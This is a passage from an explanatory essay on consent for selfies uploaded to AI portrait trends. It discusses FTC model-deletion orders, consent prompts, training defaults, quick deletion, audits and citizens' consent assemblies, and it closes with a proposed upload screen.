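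The order became final in May 2021. It required Everalbum to delete the photos of people who had left and, within 90 days, the face templates it had made without express consent. The company also had to delete any models or algorithms "developed in whole or in part" with users' biometric information. Rohit Chopra, then a commissioner, wrote that the company had to "forfeit the fruits of its deception" and noted that the commission had previously let offenders keep such technology, as World Privacy Forum's *FTC proposes precedent setting face recognition settlement* reports.

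In 2023 the FTC accused Ring, Amazon's home camera company, of using customers' videos to train algorithms without proper consent, and the settlement required Ring to delete models derived from those videos. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid had used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters. A 2024 order gave it 45 days to delete the pictures and any models derived from them, and banned it from using face recognition in its shops for five years. *The Law of Stop* (2026) points out that the Everalbum and Rite Aid orders both rely on the company's own sworn statement that it has deleted everything.

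It was easy to require Everalbum to delete its models. The company had closed its app the summer before the settlement (The Register, *Privacy pilfering project punished by FTC purge penalty*, 2021), and the models did one job that depended on users' faces. The settlement's wording would be drastic if applied to a frontier model. A company that trained on a single selfie without valid consent would have developed the model "in part" with unlawful data, and would have to destroy a system that more than a billion people might use for work, study and medical questions. No regulator is likely to think that proportionate.

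Yet an order that spares the model may not deter anyone. *Position* (2026), a paper about copyright, argues that if a company only has to delete the source files, it keeps what it gained from them, so breaking the law can be cheaper than paying for a licence. *Real Risks of Fake Data* (2024) similarly argues that fines are small compared with the loss of a valuable model. It would also be unfair if small photo apps lost their models while the largest companies kept theirs because too many people depended on them. The case for deleting a model is strongest where a company has trained it on millions of selfies without valid consent, but it hardly justifies deleting one over a handful of mistakes.

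A regulator could choose something in between. Developers usually save copies of a model during training, so a regulator could order a company to return to a copy saved before it used the selfies and repeat the later stages without them. This would be expensive but would not require training a new model from scratch. The regulator could also set a date for retiring the model, which would disrupt users less but might cost the company little if it was about to replace the model anyway. Both options require records of which photos were used to train each model.

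An order to delete a model may also come too late. *On the modification and revocation of open source licences* (2024) notes that nobody knows how the FTC would treat a company that had already released the model openly. Meta, for example, has let people download several of its language models, and deleting its own copy of one would not remove the copies on other people's computers. Companies also train new models on the output of old ones, so a new model could retain some of what an old one learned from the selfies, which regulators would find hard to check from outside.

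## What could work better than a click?

A company could ask for permission to train AI on a selfie separately, beside the upload button, and delete the selfie as soon as the portrait is ready. Other proposals restrict what companies may do with a face even if the user agrees, or let a randomly chosen group of people decide. Nobody seems to have tested any of these ideas on a photo trend, so the evidence comes from work on chatbots, websites and photo editing.

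### Asking at the moment of upload

Consent would be better informed and more specific if users agreed to the portrait and to AI training separately. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (2024), which deals with messaging services, recommends this separation. It also recommends that companies explain that opting out later won't undo earlier training, and that they ask people again after a reasonable time. A portrait tool could do all of this with a few lines of text.

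Some evidence suggests that timing matters. In *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents*, ten computer science students used an imitation of ChatGPT to summarize documents and draft emails. All ten had said beforehand that people could protect sensitive information by leaving it out. In the first session, eight showed no sign of thinking about this and sent most of the sensitive details they had been given. In the second session, a panel appeared whenever they tried to send something like a name or address, and offered to mask it. They then withheld or masked most of these details.

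The study was small, everyone used the panel second, and the tasks involved text. A portrait tool also can't mask the face it has to redraw. But the students' behaviour suggests that people who already care about privacy may still need a reminder just before they send something. The reminder itself has to contain the important facts, since only two students opened the panel's list of questions and answers and only one read any of it.

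More prompts can also make people stop reading them, and two of the students found the interruptions tedious. Cao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding U.S. Users' Security and Privacy Transparency Needs for Consumer-Facing Generative AI*, interviewed 21 people and asked them to sketch better designs. Eight of the 20 who did so wanted a short explanation before a privacy choice took effect. One wanted a warning every time the app opened, like the label on a cigarette packet, but most people would probably soon dismiss it without reading. A company could limit the fatigue by asking about training when someone uploads their first photo, remembering the answer and asking again a year later. If it asked about all photos, it wouldn't need software to detect faces first.

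### Training off by default

Some people will ignore any request, so the default decides what happens to their photos. Quebec's regulator thinks training should be off by default. *Who sets the consent signal?* reports that when a web platform switched on an opt-out from AI training for its customers, the opt-out appeared on 60% to 95% of their sites, compared with at most 2.1% when customers had to switch it on themselves. Website owners may behave differently from chatbot users, but a gap this large suggests that most people keep the default.

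Turning training off by default would stop companies from treating silence as agreement and spare people the search for a setting. *Understanding Users' Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes Towards Conversational AI Platforms* (Ali, Arunasalam and Farrukh, 2025) reports complaints about such settings, including one from a user who noticed that OpenAI had renamed its opt-out while the guides still used the old name. But the new default would not inform anyone, so most people would be protected without knowing they had a choice.

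The companies' main objection is that they would lose data that improves their models. To see how much, suppose a million people each upload one selfie, and borrow the rates from earlier studies:

- **Training on by default:** about 929,000 selfies are available, if 7.1% of people opt out, as in Malki and colleagues' survey.
- **Training off by default, with no request:** about 21,000 are available, if people turn training on as rarely as website owners turn on an opt-out.
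- **A plain question with no default:** about 625,000 are available, if people answer like the users of BizChat, of whom 30 out of 48 did not opt out.

These rates come from very different settings, so the totals are only illustrations. Still, a company that asks openly might keep well over half of the data it has now, and far more than it would get from a switch that is off by default and hidden in a menu.

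If older or darker-skinned users refused more often, the missing selfies could make a model worse at drawing them. The company could correct this by paying for pictures of people who consent. We can't tell how serious the loss would be, because OpenAI has not published how much users' selfies improve its image models. It told the Canadian regulators that it trains on only a small subset of chats, which makes it harder for the company to argue that it needs nearly all users to agree.

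### Deleting the photo once the portrait is ready

A company could delete the selfie, and any data computed from it, a few minutes after making the portrait. It would then have no selfie to leak or train on. Users who changed their minds the next day would have little left to withdraw, so prompt deletion does more to make consent revocable than any improvement to the opt-out.

People also seem to like deletion. For *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, researchers identified nine kinds of privacy and security controls in 87 chatbot apps. They then asked 354 Americans who used chatbots for emotional support how these controls would affect their willingness to use a chatbot. Deletion had the largest positive effect, ahead of processing on the user's own device, which participants had trouble understanding. Someone asking for a funny portrait may care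 less about deletion, but it is just as easy to understand.

Existing temporary chats don't go this far. According to the 2025 paper *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!*, companies still kept them for 30 days.

If the company deleted the selfie after making the portrait, users would have to upload it again to try a different hairstyle the next day. Some of the people who sketched designs for Cao and colleagues wanted to set time limits on permissions, such as "this session only", and a portrait tool could offer to keep the photo for a week. The company also has a good reason to keep uploads that its safety checks flag, since somebody might use another person's photo to make a humiliating picture. The finished portrait shows the same face, so deleting only the selfie would achieve little if the company then trained on the portrait.

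### Making the portrait on the user's phone

If the phone itself made the portrait, the company would never receive the selfie and wouldn't need permission to keep it or train on it. *G.T. v. Samsung* also gave companies a legal reason to leave face data on users' devices.

The largest image models need much more memory and computing power than a phone has, so a model small enough to fit would probably produce a poorer likeness. It might not run on cheap phones, which would exclude many people in countries where trends are popular. The company also couldn't check photos against lists of known abuse images unless it ran those checks on the phone. An automatic backup could still send the selfie to a company's servers.

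Companies could also use a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a server's processor whose contents the operator is not supposed to be able to read. A large model could then generate the portrait without the company seeing the photo. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* recommends that consent notices mention whether people's data has this kind of protection. Few users could judge whether the seal works, so most would have to rely on outside experts.

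### Warnings about what a photo shows

*Imago Obscura* is a photo-editing assistant developed at Carnegie Mellon University. Its developers first watched seven experienced image editors hide sensitive details in photos. The editors chose different details in the same picture, depending on why they wanted to share it and what worried them. The assistant therefore begins by asking users about both. It then lists possible risks, rates their severity and suggests fixes, such as blurring an object or replacing it with a generated one. In a birthday photo, for example, it might point out that the candle on the cake reveals a child's age.

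The researchers tested it with 15 people aged 18 to 31. Each brought two photos they had shared online and two they had held back because of privacy concerns. Participants rated the privacy risk of every photo before and after using the assistant. On a five-point scale, the average rating fell by 2.26 points for the photos they had held back. It fell by only 0.13 points for the photos they had shared, a change that was not statistically significant. The edits did not significantly change how well participants thought the pictures conveyed what they wanted to share.

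These ratings measure how risky a photo felt to participants, who knew what the assistant was for, and the study had no comparison group. In a separate technical test, the assistant identified about 70% of sensitive objects, so a user who trusted it completely would miss some. The researchers saw this danger in some participants, who became more confident about sharing because they believed the assistant had dealt with every risk. Others rejected edits that made a picture look fake.

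A tool like this could help Ana before she uploads her family photo. It might suggest cropping out Maya or blurring a street sign. One participant did reconsider a photo after sharing it, because a friend in the background cared a lot about privacy. The tool would help less with a selfie, since the portrait tool needs to see Ana's face.

The assistant is also awkward for this purpose because it uses GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to find the risks. Someone unsure about sending a selfie to OpenAI would have to send it there to get advice. The researchers suggest that models running on the user's device could solve this, but they haven't studied how much worse the results would be. They also deliberately left out the risk of giving photos to an AI provider, so the assistant informs people about what strangers might see in a photo but not about AI training.

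### Limits that users cannot waive

A law could forbid companies from building face templates from photos in prompts, even if the user consents. A company then could not legally turn a selfie uploaded for a 1980s portrait into a template for finding that person in other pictures. People's privacy would depend less on consent, though their consent would be no more informed or freely given. Illinois already has a similar rule, which bans companies from selling a face template even with the person's permission.

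Popular services may be able to operate under such a limit, since people continued to post photos on Facebook after it shut down its face recognition system in 2021. A complete ban on templates would be more disruptive for portrait tools, because some of them use a face encoder to get a good likeness. It could also interfere with age checks and with finding every copy of a person's face when she asks for deletion. A narrower rule would let a company compute a template for the task the user requested, but require it to delete the template immediately and forbid it to compare the template with anyone else's. That would be harder to enforce than a complete ban, because an inspector would have to find out what the company did with the template as well as whether it made one.

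Fixed limits also override people who are happy to take the risk. An adult might like a chatbot that recognizes her in every photo, and telling her she can't have one is a little patronizing. This objection has less force if the ban covers only photos in prompts, because she could still sign up for a photo album that groups pictures by face. The case for a limit is strongest where people cannot foresee the consequences and cannot replace what they have given away, as with a face template. It is weaker for training an image model, where many people would willingly contribute a selfie and the risk to each is probably small.

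### Checking that deletion happens

Users can't see whether a company has deleted anything. One person Cao and colleagues interviewed had looked at the privacy settings in ChatGPT and said, "I don't have a lot of faith in those toggle switches." Four of the 21 interviewees wanted independent evaluations of AI companies. One compared this to organic food, which he would trust more if both government and private certifiers checked it.

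Without such checks, people rely on poor substitutes such as popularity. Fourteen participants had chosen an AI tool partly because it was popular, and ten of them took its popularity as a sign that it protected privacy and security well. A photo trend could therefore make a tool seem safer by making it more popular.

An auditor could test deletion the way a mystery shopper tests a store. The auditor would open ordinary accounts, upload photos of volunteers, delete some and leave others for the company to delete on schedule. After the deadline, the auditor would search the company's storage, backups and training data for copies. The same method could show whether photos from accounts with training switched off had ended up in a training set.

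Audits would strengthen revocability by giving people some evidence that withdrawing a photo has an effect. Audits would also require more openness than the Canadian investigators got from OpenAI, or than the FTC asked for when it accepted companies' sworn statements. An auditor with full access could see private pictures, which is a risk. An auditor chosen and paid by the company might be reluctant to report a failure. A small photo app might not be able to afford an audit.

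### Letting a randomly chosen group decide

Kyi and colleagues propose "consent assemblies," in which a group of ordinary people decides on behalf of everyone affected whether to allow a use of data. The model is the citizens' assembly, which Ireland has used for questions such as abortion and same-sex marriage. Organizers usually invite 10,000 to 30,000 people at random, then select 30 to 200 of the volunteers by lottery so that the group resembles the population in traits such as age, gender and income. A consent assembly might also need both people who care a lot about privacy and people who don't.

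A regulator or company would submit a request, and a neutral body such as a data protection authority would run the assembly. Members would hear from the company and from independent experts, discuss the request and then accept it, reject it or accept it with conditions, such as a limit on how long companies could keep the data. Kyi and colleagues suggest that an assembly should pass on only recommendations that at least 75% of its members support. Regulators or companies that didn't follow a recommendation would have to explain why.

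In one of the paper's two scenarios, a start-up offers to pay several online platforms for pictures their users have uploaded, so that it can train an image generator. The users had agreed to "sharing data with third parties", but many did so before such generators existed. The platforms can't trace everyone in the pictures, some of whom never had an account, so they ask for an assembly that includes people who uploaded photos to the platforms and people who didn't. A second assembly consists of women and racialized people, because AI systems have harmed these groups. After hearing from the companies and experts, the members refuse, because the original consent did not cover a technology that users could not have expected. The start-up could ask a new assembly about photos uploaded more recently.

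Kyi and colleagues invented this outcome, so it is not evidence that a real assembly would refuse. They asked an expert on citizens' assemblies to check that the scenarios were realistic, but nobody has yet run a consent assembly. There is better evidence that ordinary citizens' assemblies can reach agreement. The paper cites a study in which three-quarters of proposed policies had support from more than 90% of members.

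An assembly's decisions would bind people who disagree with them, possibly as many as a quarter of those it represents, even if its members reflect the public perfectly. Kyi and colleagues acknowledge that this reduces individual autonomy, and want people to be able to opt out. But an opt-out brings back the original problem, since it protects only those who know about it. Companies might also try to influence the members. A large assembly can take about 20 days of meetings, and a photo trend may be over by then.

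Assemblies therefore seem better suited to old photos and bystanders, where a company cannot easily ask the people shown, than to a selfie someone is about to upload. Ana, who is looking at the screen, can answer for herself. An assembly could still help her by deciding in advance what the screen should show, what the default should be and how long a company may keep a training copy. Kyi and colleagues similarly describe assemblies as a way to set defaults that individuals can change.

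### A new upload step for the 1980s trend

The strongest practical combination for a chatbot is probably a separate request with no preselected answer, quick deletion, a ban on face templates and an outside audit. It leaves out processing on the phone, because people join these trends for a likeness that small models may not achieve. Suppose Ana attaches her selfie, pastes in the prompt for a 1980s portrait and sees this:

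> **Your photo.** We will use it to make this portrait and delete it within an hour, unless a safety check flags it or a court orders us to keep it. We will not make a face template from it. An outside auditor checks our deletions.
>
> **Who is in it?**
> - Only me
> - Other people too
>
> **May we also train our image models on this photo and the finished portrait?** You will get the same portrait either way.
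> - Yes, keep copies for up to 12 months. I can withdraw them, but a model that has already trained on them will not forget them.
> - No
>
> **Make my portrait**

The text is about 100 words long, and Ana has to tap two answers before the last button works. If she chooses "Other people too", the question about training disappears and the chatbot offers to crop or blur the others. Users under 18 never see that question, and the company doesn't train on their photos.

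| Ana's answers | Uploaded photo | Finished portrait | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only me; no | Deleted within an hour | Stays in her chat until she deletes it | None |
| Only me; yes | Deleted from the chat within an hour; training copy kept for up to 12 months | Stays in her chat; training copy kept for up to 12 months | Allowed |
| Other people too | Deleted within an hour | Stays in her chat until she deletes it | None |

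When she uploads another photo, the chatbot asks only who is in it. For a year, it keeps her answer about training and shows it beside the upload button, where she can change it. Some participants in Cao and colleagues' study sketched permanent reminders like this.

The company can let Ana withdraw her training copy only if it can find that copy. It could store the copy under a random code instead of her name and save the code only on her phone. An employee looking through the training data then could not directly connect the picture to her account, but she could use the code to have it deleted. If she lost her phone, she could no longer do this unless she still had the original selfie and the company could search for its hash.

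The screen relies on Ana to be honest about who is in the photo, and it can't protect a portrait that she later posts publicly. It might also drive away some users who would rather not think about training while they are having fun. A company could test the new screen during the next trend by showing it to a random selection of users and the existing one to everyone else, then comparing how many people in each group finish their portraits. The next day, it could ask both groups what they think will happen to their photos.
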